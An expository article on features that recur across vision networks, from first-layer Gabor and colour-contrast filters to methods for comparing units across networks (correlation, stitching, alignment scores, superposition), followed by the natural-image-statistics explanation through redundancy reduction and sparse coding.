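# Recurring features in vision networks, from Gabor filters to high-level units

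## What it means for two vision networks to share a feature

An artificial neural network for vision takes the pixels of an image and passes them through a series of numerical steps, called layers, to produce an output such as the label "dog". Training starts the network's weights, the numbers that govern these steps, at random values and adjusts them a little at a time, over many images, until the outputs fit the task. Two networks with different starting values, layouts or tasks therefore end up with different weights. Even so, researchers often find the same features in them: Gabor filters (striped patterns that fade out from the center along a bell curve and respond to edges of one orientation and width) in the first layer, curve and texture detectors further on, and detectors for faces or parts of objects near the output.

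Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether networks that perform equally well contain largely the same features or very different ones. In *Zoom In*, an essay on single units and their connections, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) speculated that analogous features form across models and tasks, a claim they called universality. Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on what "feature" and "the same" mean.

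### From pixels to activation maps

Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional. The input is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A first-layer filter might cover 11 × 11 pixels with one weight per pixel and colour, 363 weights in all. The layer multiplies each pixel value under the filter by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in most networks replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is an activation function called ReLU. The filter then moves along by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and the layer repeats the calculation. The results form a new grid, the filter's activation map.

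Li and colleagues trained a variant of the 2012 classifier AlexNet whose first layer has 96 filters, each producing a map of 55 × 55 values. These maps, or channels, are the input to the second layer, whose filters have weights for 96 channels instead of three colours. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so all 3,025 values in its map measure the same thing at different places. Researchers therefore treat the whole channel as one unit, or neuron. Olah and colleagues use "feature" to mean a weighted combination of the units in a layer, or a "direction", the simplest of which is a single unit.

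The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence its response at one position. For a first-layer unit this is the patch under the filter, and it widens with every layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width for a network with filter widths k₁, k₂, … and strides s₁, s₂, …:

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

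A unit whose receptive field covers only a few pixels can't detect a face. Three layers of 3-pixel filters with stride 1 give a field 7 pixels wide. With stride 2 in the first layer it is 11, because each later step then covers twice the distance in the image. By the last convolutional layers the width is 195 pixels in AlexNet and 483 in ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. In practice, a unit responds mainly to a smaller central area, because central pixels reach it by more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the influence as bell-shaped and confined to a fraction of the theoretical field.

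### Units in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer from language processing to create the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the Base model. This step is a convolution, as *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) points out, so a vision transformer also has first-layer filters that we can look at. The model adds position information to each vector and puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. A classifier uses the class token's final state.

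The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in the Base model, each with two parts. Attention adds a weighted mixture of information from all the other vectors to each vector, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each vector separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072, applying GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and then reducing it back to 768. A unit in a transformer is one of those 3,072 coordinates. Its values for the 196 patches, laid out on the 14 × 14 grid, form an activation map comparable to one from a convolutional network.

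In a vision transformer, attention can connect any two patches, so the receptive field can span the whole image from the first block. Every layer of a convolutional network is built to be local and to treat all positions the same way, whereas only the MLP layers of a transformer are. If both kinds of network contain the same feature, the built-in structure of convolution can't fully explain it.

### Kinds of training

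A shared feature might also come from a shared task. The classic task is to predict human labels, usually those of ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP learned to match images with their captions. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the early models that combine images and text. Self-supervised training uses no labels and makes a task from the images themselves, such as filling in hidden patches or giving similar vectors to two altered copies of one photograph.

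Models that produce images are called generative, and models that label or encode them are called discriminative. In a generative adversarial network, one network turns random numbers into a picture while another learns to tell its pictures from photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image step by step. Two ImageNet classifiers may share a feature because both were trained on the ImageNet classes. That explanation is much weaker when a classifier shares the feature with a generator trained without labels.

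### Four senses of "the same feature"

The most direct comparison is between weights. In the first layer, one can display each filter as a small colour image and compare the images side by side. In deeper layers, the weights refer to the channels of the layer below, whose order is arbitrary. Li and colleagues point out that shuffling the units of a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, leaves the network's computation unchanged. Comparing deeper weights therefore requires putting the units in a common order first. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) does this by joining each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector, then reordering the units of every network so that these vectors lie as close as possible to a common average. Even then, the comparison misses units that compute the same response in different ways, such as a wheel detector that relies on round outlines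 in one network and on spokes in another.

Another way to compare units is to ignore their weights and look at which stimuli activate them. Neuroscientists describe cells this way using tuning curves, which show how a cell's response changes as the stimulus changes. For artificial units, Olah and colleagues collect the photographs with the strongest responses, draw synthetic stimuli at many angles, and compute images that excite the unit as much as possible. If a unit in each of two networks responds mainly to faces, both count as face units. This comparison covers only the stimuli someone tried, and it favours features that people have a word for.

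Correlation needs no words. The experimenter feeds the same images to both networks, records the activations X and Y of one unit from each, and computes

r = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y),

where μ is a unit's mean and σ its standard deviation. For convolutional layers Li and colleagues take the average over images and over positions in the map. The result does not depend on the size of the activations, so a unit with values ten times as large can still match perfectly. It does depend on the images. Olah and colleagues imagine a detector for fur texture and a detector for the whole body of a dog. On ordinary photographs the two would correlate highly, since dogs have fur, though they are quite different features. A fur rug would tell them apart, if the test set happened to contain one.

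The remaining sense is practical: two parts are the same if one can stand in for the other. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) poses the question as whether network B can do its task with the representations of network A. To find out, an experimenter joins the layers of A up to some point to the layers of B after some point, with a small trainable stitching layer T in between:

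stitched(x) = B_end( T( A_front(x) ) ).

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) traces the method to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who used a 1 × 1 convolution for T. This layer recombines channels at each position without mixing neighbouring positions. If the stitched network is as accurate as B, A's layer contains the information B's later layers need.

Training normally adjusts T until the labels come out right, but T may achieve this with activations unlike any that B's own early layers would produce. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, suspect that some successful stitches work this way. A remedy in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* is direct matching, which fits T to reproduce B's activations rather than its labels. Stitching also mixes units freely, so on its own it tells us little about individual units. *Similarity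 of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, separates measures of internal activations from measures of network behavior and treats each as a partial view.

### Three alignment scores

An experimenter can compare the activations of two whole layers at once. Let X and Y be tables of the layers' responses, with one row per image and one column per unit, each column shifted to mean zero. The experimenter looks for a matrix M that brings XM as close as possible to Y, and reports the correlation between the two. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compares scores that differ only in the constraints they place on M.

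In permutation alignment, M may only reorder the units. Each unit gets exactly one partner, and the score is the average correlation within pairs under the best pairing, so it is high only if individual units resemble each other. Layers of unequal size need a looser rule. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) lets each unit divide its weight among several partners. One could also give every unit its best match and allow repeats, but Khosla and Williams warn that a wide layer then looks similar to almost anything because it has so many candidates.

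Procrustes alignment allows any rotation or reflection. These preserve all distances and angles between images' response vectors, so the score compares which images the layers place close together and which far apart. Linear alignment allows any M, including one that stretches some directions and drops others. It measures how well weighted sums of one layer's responses predict the other's, and the score depends on which layer predicts the other. A layer with ten independent features can perfectly predict a layer with only three of them, but the second layer cannot predict the other seven. Kapoor and colleagues average the scores for the two directions of prediction.

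Every reordering is a special case of a rotation or reflection, and every rotation or reflection is a linear map. The error on the images used to fit M therefore cannot increase as the rule loosens. But a linear map between two layers of 512 units has 262,144 free entries and can fit noise, so careful researchers compute the score on images not used in the fit. For convolutional layers, Kapoor and colleagues keep only the central value of each activation map. This saves a lot of computation but risks a low score when two networks have the same feature in slightly different positions.

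### A worked example, and the question of axes

Take a network with two units, a and b, that have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with each other. A second network has the units

c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2.

Units a and c have the same variance, and their covariance is that variance divided by √2, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The correlations of a with d and of b with c are also 0.71, and that of b with d is −0.71. The best one-to-one pairing matches a with d and b with c, which gives a permutation score of 0.71. The square of this correlation is 0.5, so each unit's single-unit match leaves half of its variance unexplained.

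The second network still has all the information in a and b, since a = (c + d)/√2 and b = (c − d)/√2. If we plot each image as a point with coordinates (a, b), then plotting (d, c) instead gives the same cloud of points rotated by 45 degrees. The Procrustes and linear scores are therefore both exactly 1.

Two networks can represent the same information along different axes. If only a linear step follows the layer, the choice of axes hardly matters, because the next weights can undo any rotation. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes the last features of a classifier this way. They affect the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) only through a linear output layer, so many sets of axes give nearly the same predictions, and a feature need not occupy the same coordinate in every training run.

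An activation function makes the choice of axes matter because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose a and b are the first network's values before ReLU, and c and d are the second's. One image gives a = 0 and b = 1, and another gives a = b = 0.5. ReLU leaves both pairs unchanged. In the second network, the first image gives c = 0.71 and d = −0.71, which ReLU turns into 0.71 and 0. The second image also gives 0.71 and 0, so the second network no longer distinguishes the two images. Researchers call a basis privileged when its individual units carry meaning, and not only the space they span. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes such special axes to the activation function. In a transformer, GELU acts on the coordinates inside the MLP and not on the vectors that run between blocks, which is a reason to look for meaningful units in the MLP.

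An activation function can make some axes better than others without making two networks learn the same ones. Khosla and Williams describe the dispute as "tuning matters" versus "geometry is all you need". Kapoor and colleagues test whether the original axes are arbitrary by randomly rotating one network's responses and recomputing the permutation score. If the axes are arbitrary, the score should stay about the same. But if both networks had the same two units, a and b, for example, rotating one network's responses by 45 degrees would lower the score from 1 to 0.71.

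### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units have no single meaning to compare. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such units are called polysemantic, while units that respond to one thing are called monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions but can fit far more that are nearly perpendicular. The interference between two features does little harm if they seldom occur in the same image.

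Superposition lowers the scores even when two networks contain identical features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate how much in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. A unit that mixes n uncorrelated features in equal parts has a correlation of 1/√n with a unit for just one of them, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. If one network groups its features as (1,2), (3,4) and so on, and the other as (2,3), (4,5) and so on, the best-matching units share one of their two features and have a correlation of only 0.5.

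A rotation can't always repair this, as it did for a and b. Two units can represent only a two-dimensional projection of three independent features, and two networks may have different projections, which no linear map can turn into each other. Longon and colleagues therefore try to separate the features before comparing networks. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They then match dictionary entries, so the quality of the match is limited by the quality of the dictionary.

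### The untrained baseline

Two networks can agree to some extent even if neither has learned anything. When networks with random weights process the same photographs, both compute local sums over neighbouring pixels. In the first layers the result is close to a linear function of the image, so a linear map can align the two networks quite well. Matching each unit with its most correlated unit in the other network raises the measured agreement further, since the best of several hundred random correlations will usually be well above zero.

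For this reason researchers repeat the measurement on untrained networks with random weights, and attribute to learning only the agreement above that baseline. Longon and colleagues also run their comparison with a randomly initialised autoencoder, since a larger and sparser set of features could raise the score by itself. A shared feature can still be real when the baseline is high, but the architecture or the method is then enough to produce the agreement. The baseline doesn't control for the influence of the training images, because the random weights were not trained on them. Two trained networks may agree simply because both learned from the same photographs, and checking this requires networks trained on different ones.

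## Gabor and colour-contrast filters in the first layer

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that networks trained on images tend to learn first-layer filters resembling Gabor filters or blobs of colour, whatever the dataset or training objective. According to the paper, this pattern is so common that any other result on natural images makes researchers suspect badly chosen training settings or a bug. That suspicion may bias the evidence, because if researchers fix or discard networks with odd-looking filters, the published networks will look more uniform than trained networks as a whole.

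### The Gabor function

The function bears the name of the physicist Dennis Gabor, who proposed a one-dimensional version in 1946. In two dimensions it is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ),

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

Here x and y give a pixel's position relative to the filter's centre, and x′ and y′ give the same position in coordinates rotated by θ, so that x′ runs across the stripes and y′ along them. The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential is a bell-shaped envelope that makes them fade away from the centre. The wavelength λ is the width in pixels of one positive and one negative stripe together. The angle θ is the direction in which the stripes alternate, so θ = 0 gives vertical stripes. The phase ψ shifts the stripes within the envelope. With ψ = 0, a positive stripe lies at the centre and the filter responds best to a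 bright line, while with ψ = −π/2, the border between two stripes lies there and the filter responds best to an edge. The width σ controls how quickly the filter fades, and γ controls its shape, with values below 1 stretching it along the stripes.

Take λ = 4, θ = 0, ψ = −π/2, σ = 1 and γ = 1 on a grid of 5 × 5 pixels. For x from −2 to 2 the cosine equals 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, and multiplying by the envelope gives these weights:

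| | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| y = 1 | 0 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| y = 0 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| y = −1 | 0 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| y = −2 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

For a vertical edge, with dark pixels (value 0) on the left and bright pixels (value 1) from x = 0 rightwards, the filter's negative weights multiply zeros and its positive weights multiply ones, so the response is 0.08 + 0.37 + 0.61 + 0.37 + 0.08 = 1.51. For a horizontal edge, bright from y = 0 upwards, each bright row contains a negative and a positive weight of the same size, which cancel, so the response is 0. A diagonal edge gives just under 1. A uniformly bright patch also gives 0, so the response doesn't depend on overall brightness.

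The response also depends on the edge's exact position. If the bright region begins one pixel further left, it covers both columns of weights and the response falls to 0, though the filter still responds to the edge at another position in its activation map. If the bright side is on the left, the response is −1.51, which ReLU turns into zero. A filter with all signs reversed would respond to that edge. Olah and colleagues observe that Gabor filters in vision networks almost always come in such pairs, and that units in InceptionV1's second layer combine the two to detect an edge whichever side is dark.

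### Colour-contrast filters

A first-layer filter responds to brightness if its weights for red, green and blue are the same, and can respond to colour if they differ.

A simple colour-contrast filter uses the envelope without the stripes, scaled so that its weights add up to 1. These weights are multiplied by −1 for red, 0 for green and 1 for blue. A pure blue patch, (0, 0, 1), gives a response of 1. An orange patch, (1, 0.5, 0), gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. White, black and every grey give 0 because the red and blue terms cancel. This filter is a blob, with a preferred colour but no preferred orientation.

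A filter can also respond to colour and orientation together, for example by using the striped grid from the table for blue and its negative for red. A border with orange on the left and blue on the right then gives about 3, since both columns of weights contribute 1.51. A uniform blue patch and a black-and-white edge both give 0. Many real first-layer filters similarly have one colour on one side and roughly its opposite on the other.

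### AlexNet and the repair of its first layer

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet on two GPUs because the network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, half on each GPU, applied in steps of 4 pixels. Second-layer filters receive input only from the 48 first-layer channels on their own GPU, while third-layer filters receive input from both GPUs.

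The first-layer filters on one of AlexNet's two processors were largely insensitive to colour, and those on the other were largely specific to it. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this division in every run, whatever the starting weights, although the processors could swap roles. They attribute it to the restricted connections between the processors. Nobody assigned the roles, so this division recurs as well as the types of filter. *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019) describes a similar division in primate vision. In some regions of the visual cortex, cells respond to colour and are insensitive to orientation, while cells in the regions between them are highly selective for orientation and respond to brightness. However, the AlexNet result rests on inspecting the filters by eye, and it depends on a wiring plan that most later networks do not have.

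AlexNet's first layer also had defects. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found that its filters were a mix of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Some filters were "dead", meaning that they had hardly any structure. In the second layer, Zeiler and Fergus also found aliasing, in which a fine pattern is mistaken for a coarse one because the samples are too far apart. For example, if a filter moves in steps of 4 pixels over stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, it lands on the same part of the pattern each time, so its output is the same everywhere, as it would be without stripes. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, the output repeats every 20.

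Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride to 2. With a stride of 2, the response to the 5-pixel stripes has the correct period. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, the aliasing disappeared from the second layer, and classification improved. The better-looking filters may not have caused the improvement in classification, because the smaller stride also gives the next layer about four times as many positions.

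They also found that a few filters grew much stronger than the rest during training, so they shrank any filter whose weights had a root-mean-square size above 0.1 back to that value. They call this crucial in the first layer, where the inputs run from about −128 to 128. Poor settings can thus spoil the usual pattern even when the data and the task are ordinary, which supports treating an odd first layer as a sign of a fault.

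### How closely real filters fit the description

In InceptionV1, 85% of the first-layer filters detect lines or contrasting colours, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, which summarises a classification of units by Olah and colleagues. Olah and colleagues call these filters messy compared with those of other models. They suspect that the training signal reached the early layers only weakly, because the network predates batch normalisation and other methods that make deep networks easier to train. *The Shape of Events* (2026) displays all 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34 and describes the same two types, colour-opponent filters and Gabor-like edge detectors. It also scores the filters by how closely their weights agree across the three colours and between neighbouring pixels. These scores do not rely on visual judgement, but they do not test whether a filter has a Gabor shape.

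A stricter test is to fit a Gabor function to each learned filter. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) does this in a network that filters the image once before the layer being tested. The fit gives every filter a position and an orientation. The filters are sharply tuned for orientation and none are plain blobs, though some have more complicated shapes that are not Gabors.

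*LGN-CNN* (2019) compares an ordinary convolutional network with one that has an extra single-filter layer in front, modelled on the relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. Gabor filters appear in the first layer of the ordinary network and the second layer of the modified one, though the extra filter changes how elongated they are. A network with no Gabors in its first layer may therefore still have them in the next.

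Some researchers build the Gabor function into the network. In *GaborNet* (2019), the network learns only the function's parameters, and the formula gives the weights. The five parameters above determine a whole Gabor, whereas an 11 × 11 grid for one colour has 121 free weights. GaborNet starts with wavelengths of 4, 5.7, 8 and 11.3 pixels and so on, each about 1.4 times the one before. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) finds that networks with such restricted layers come close to the accuracy of standard networks on several datasets, and sometimes exceed it. The restricted filters converge to blobs and to edges and bars of various sizes, much like AlexNet's. A Gabor looks like a blob when its stripes are wider than its envelope. The resemblance to AlexNet's filters is only in spatial pattern, because the restricted filters do not combine colours as AlexNet's do.

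### Networks whose filters show no Gabors

Many networks use 3 × 3 pixel filters in the first layer, and it is hard to say what a Gabor would look like at that size. The middle nine weights of the worked example still detect vertical edges, with a response of 1.34 to the aligned edge and 0 to the perpendicular one. But a 3 × 3 grid has no room for stripes that repeat or fade, so subtracting one column from another describes the filter about as well as a Gabor does. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks as Generic Feature Extractors* (2017) displays the 96 first-layer filters of an AlexNet-style network but omits the deeper 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 filters as too small to show anything. A stack of small layers can still compute a Gabor-like response over a wider area, but it isn't visible in the weights of any single layer.

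This affects several modern designs. The convolutional versions of CLIP start with three small convolutions instead of a single 7 × 7 one. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network known for large kernels, starts with filters of only 4 × 4 pixels. Its 7 × 7 kernels come later and are depthwise, meaning that each filters a single channel of the previous layer's output rather than the pixels. In both cases, comparing pictures of the first-layer filters with AlexNet's would give little evidence about whether the networks compute similar things.

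The learning rule can matter too. Most of the networks above learn from labels by backpropagation, which sends the error at the output back through every layer. *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* uses no labels and a local rule, which changes each weight according to the activity of the units it connects, without an error signal from the output. The resulting filters look very different from those of AlexNet and ResNet-18. The comparison is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, because the standard networks are much deeper and learned from full-resolution images. Still, it suggests that not every method of learning from natural images produces the familiar first layer. It is weaker evidence about mainstream self-supervised training, which also uses backpropagation.

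A colour network that learns its first layer only from grey pictures cannot develop colour-contrast filters. A common way to feed grey pictures to such a network is to copy the grey values into all three colour channels, as *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks as Generic Feature Extractors* does with handwritten digits. Because the three channels are identical, the red, green and blue weights at a given position always receive the same correction during training. The differences between these weights stay as they were at the random start, or shrink if training also penalises large weights.

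### Vision transformers

The first-layer filters of a vision transformer are those of its patch embedding. The Base model has 768 of them, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues displayed the leading principal components of these filters rather than the filters themselves. These components are the patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters, and each filter is a weighted sum of such patterns. The components look like simple striped and coloured patterns, but this does not establish that the transformer has Gabor filters.

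The principal components of a layer's filters can be clean Gabors even when none of the filters is one. Let v be a vertical Gabor and h the same Gabor turned by 90 degrees, and suppose that a layer has four filters: 2v + h, 2v − h, and the negatives of both. Each filter is a plaid, a mixture of vertical and horizontal stripes, yet their principal components are exactly v and h. Clean components therefore show which patterns the filters are collectively built from, but not whether any single unit detects an edge of one orientation.

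There is also little reason for individual units to do so. The embedding is separated from the next linear maps only by a normalisation step, with no activation function, so its basis is hardly privileged. It also maps 768 pixel values to 768 outputs, so it can in principle keep all the information in a patch. AlexNet's filters reduce 363 values to 96 at each position, so they have to be more selective.

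*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, compares the first 28 principal components of the embedding with early convolutional filters. It finds oriented structure in both, but the transformer's patterns spread over a larger area. The survey considers this consistent with the ability of transformers to relate distant parts of the image. That reading seems doubtful for this layer, since each filter covers only its own patch. A simpler possibility is that the method produces the spread. Principal components of natural image patches are patterns of nearly one frequency that fill the patch. They lack the envelope that makes a Gabor fade towards its edges and distinguishes it from plain stripes.

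*Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) applies each filter separately to a patch and displays the result, which it describes as a partial view of that patch. Overlaying the views from all 768 filters gives a picture of the whole embedding. This shows what the filters pass on from a given image but does not sort them into edge and colour detectors. Some later transformers replace the patch embedding with a convolutional stem, a short stack of ordinary convolutions. The stem restores overlapping filters followed by an activation function, but its kernels are usually 3 × 3, which is too small to inspect, as explained above.

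### What a visual match proves

A match between two filters means more in the first layer than in later layers, because first-layer filters with the same weights compute the same function of the pixels before any activation function. But researchers usually make the weaker claim that two layers both contain Gabors, which can differ in how they respond to an edge. In the worked example, a vertical and a horizontal Gabor are applied to an edge, and one gives 1.51 while the other gives 0. AlexNet and the repaired network of Zeiler and Fergus both have Gabor-like filters, but they cover different ranges of stripe width.

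The most active types of filter also differ between networks. Li and colleagues ranked the first-layer filters of three networks with the same architecture by average activation, which varied by a factor of ten or more within a layer. In one network, the two most active filters responded to constant regions of black and light blue, but none of the eight most active filters in either of the other two networks did.

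One can measure the similarity of whole layers without looking at pictures. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, find the principal components u₁, u₂, … of small patches from the training images and compute

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²,

where w₁ to w_K are the layer's filters. The list of values eᵢ, which they call the energy profile, records how sensitive the layer is to each component, from coarse patterns to fine ones. It works for 3 × 3 filters too. In trained networks the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies. Between copies of VGG11, an 11-layer network, trained from different starting weights, the profiles have a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 on three datasets. Between VGG11 and ResNet-18 it is 0.80 to 0.92, and between a trained VGG11 and its own starting weights it is close to zero.

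The agreement therefore results from training, but it concerns the layer as a whole. Rotating the filters into mixtures of each other does not change the profile, so a layer of plaids and a layer of clean Gabors can have the same profile. Permutation alignment, which does pair individual filters, is highest in the earliest layers of the convolutional networks that Kapoor and colleagues compared.

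Networks converge on these filters, but deep networks can recognise objects almost as well without them. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest. In deep networks performance hardly changed, because later layers compensated. The restricted networks also did well with only Gabors in the first layer.

Chowers and Weiss also trained VGG11 on labels assigned at random, which it could only memorise, and the energy profile still had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the one learned from true labels. They attribute this to the statistics of the images and the way gradient descent works. They could break the agreement, however, by choosing labels that depend on what the first layer measures. They ranked the images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by how strongly one principal component was present in each, and cut the ranking into ten classes.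 For the 15th component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to about 0. Ordinary object labels have almost no correlation with any single component, both in CIFAR-10 and in a ten-class part of ImageNet.

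## Natural image statistics as an explanation of Gabor-like filters

Neuroscientists found Gabor-like responses in animals decades before AlexNet, and were the first to explain them by the statistics of natural images. In the late 1950s Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in cats' primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Some cells, which they named simple cells, responded to a bar or edge of one orientation at one place. A simple cell has excitatory regions, where light raises its activity, next to inhibitory regions, where light lowers it. Under diffuse light their effects cancel, just as the positive and negative weights of a Gabor filter cancel on a uniformly bright patch.

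*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) describes the receptive fields of simple cells as localised, oriented and bandpass. A bandpass cell responds only to stripes within a limited range of widths, typically 1 to 2 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency). A theory of simple cells has to account for all three properties together.

### Barlow's proposal

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that sensory relays remove redundancy, the part of a message that the receiver could predict from the rest. He wanted a short statement of what a relay does. He compared the neuroscience of his day to the study of a bird's wing by people who know nothing about flight, who could describe the wing in detail and still miss that it pushes air downwards.

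Information theory makes this precise. The entropy H of a signal measures, in bits, how unpredictable it is. If the activities a₁, …, aₙ of n cells depend on each other, then

H(a₁, …, aₙ) < H(a₁) + … + H(aₙ),

and the gap between the two sides is the redundancy. It vanishes only if the cells are statistically independent.

V1 has many more cells than the optic nerve has fibres, so it can't be minimizing the number of cells. In the later paper *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow conceded that he had overemphasized compression and the use of few neurons, but he still considered redundancy itself important. A code can use many cells and still be efficient if only a few are active at a time.

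### What is regular about natural images

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, because surfaces tend to change slowly in brightness. The same regularity appears when the image is written as a sum of striped waves. In natural images, a wave's strength falls roughly as 1/f, where f is its spatial frequency. Its power, which is the square of its strength, therefore falls roughly as 1/f², so coarse patterns account for most of the variance. Before learning, Olshausen and Field whiten the images, which means they cancel the fall in strength by multiplying each wave by f, with a cutoff at the highest frequencies.

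The correlations between pairs of pixels determine the strength of each wave in an image (the power spectrum) but not its phase, which is the position of its stripes. An edge depends on phase because waves of all frequencies pass from dark to bright at the same point at a sharp border. Shifting every wave by a random amount leaves the power spectrum unchanged but turns the edge into a cloudy texture.

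Olshausen and Field used a picture of squiggly lines to show that the statistics of pixel pairs don't capture the lines. They collected the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart and synthesised a new image with the same statistics, and the lines were gone. When they used the joint statistics of whole 3 × 3 blocks instead, the lines came back, although the blocks cover a much smaller distance.

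The remaining regularity is that an edge filter's output is near zero on most patches and large on a few. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed and often measure how heavy the tails are by kurtosis, which is E[x⁴]/σ⁴ − 3 for a variable with mean zero and equals 0 for a Gaussian. For example, an output that is 0 on 90% of patches, 1 on 5% and −1 on 5% has a variance and an average fourth power of 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1/0.1² − 3 = 7.

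### Why removing correlations gives waves

The simplest way to reduce redundancy is to remove the pairwise correlations, and principal component analysis does this. It finds perpendicular patterns, ordered by the variance they account for, whose outputs are uncorrelated. A ring of four pixels shows what such patterns look like. Let each pixel have variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 with its two neighbours and of 0.25 with the pixel opposite. The principal components are the patterns that the table of correlations C only rescales:

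C·(1, 1, 1, 1) = 2.25 · (1, 1, 1, 1)
C·(1, 0, −1, 0) = 0.75 · (1, 0, −1, 0)
C·(1, −1, 1, −1) = 0.25 · (1, −1, 1, −1)

The fourth component, (0, 1, 0, −1), is a shifted copy of (1, 0, −1, 0) with the same factor. All four components are waves that run around the whole ring, and their variance falls with frequency. A local edge such as (1, −1, 0, 0) is not a component, since C turns it into (0.5, −0.5, −0.25, 0.25), which is not a multiple of it. The components are waves whenever correlations depend only on the distance between pixels, which is approximately true of natural images.

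In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, published the same year, Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes. The components were not localised, and the vast majority did not resemble any known cortical receptive field. A few of the first ones seem oriented, but only because they combine a small number of low-frequency waves. Images with the same power spectrum but random phases, which contain no edges, gave components that looked identical.

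Principal components are also only one of many ways to decorrelate. If a set of filters gives uncorrelated outputs of equal variance, any rotation of those outputs is uncorrelated too. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) describes two extremes among the solutions. Principal component analysis gives waves that span the whole patch, while zero-phase whitening gives every pixel its own small filter, which compares the pixel with its surroundings and has no preferred orientation. Gabor-like filters lie between these extremes, and pairwise statistics give no reason to prefer them.

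### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field made the choice by asking for sparseness, meaning that few coefficients should be active for any given image. They model an image patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ, called basis functions, with coefficients aᵢ that change from patch to patch. Both are chosen to minimise

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σᵢ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, where σᵢ is the typical size of the coefficient aᵢ and λ sets how much sparseness matters compared with accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three functions for S and got qualitatively similar results with each.

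Consider two codes for the same patch, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), with every σᵢ equal to 1. Their energy, the sum of squares, is 4 in both cases. The table gives the total cost of each code under a squared cost and under the three functions for S:

| Cost of one coefficient x | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 4 | 4 |
| absolute value of x | 2 | 4 |
| log(1 + x²) | 1.61 | 2.77 |
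| −exp(−x²) | −3.02 | −1.47 |

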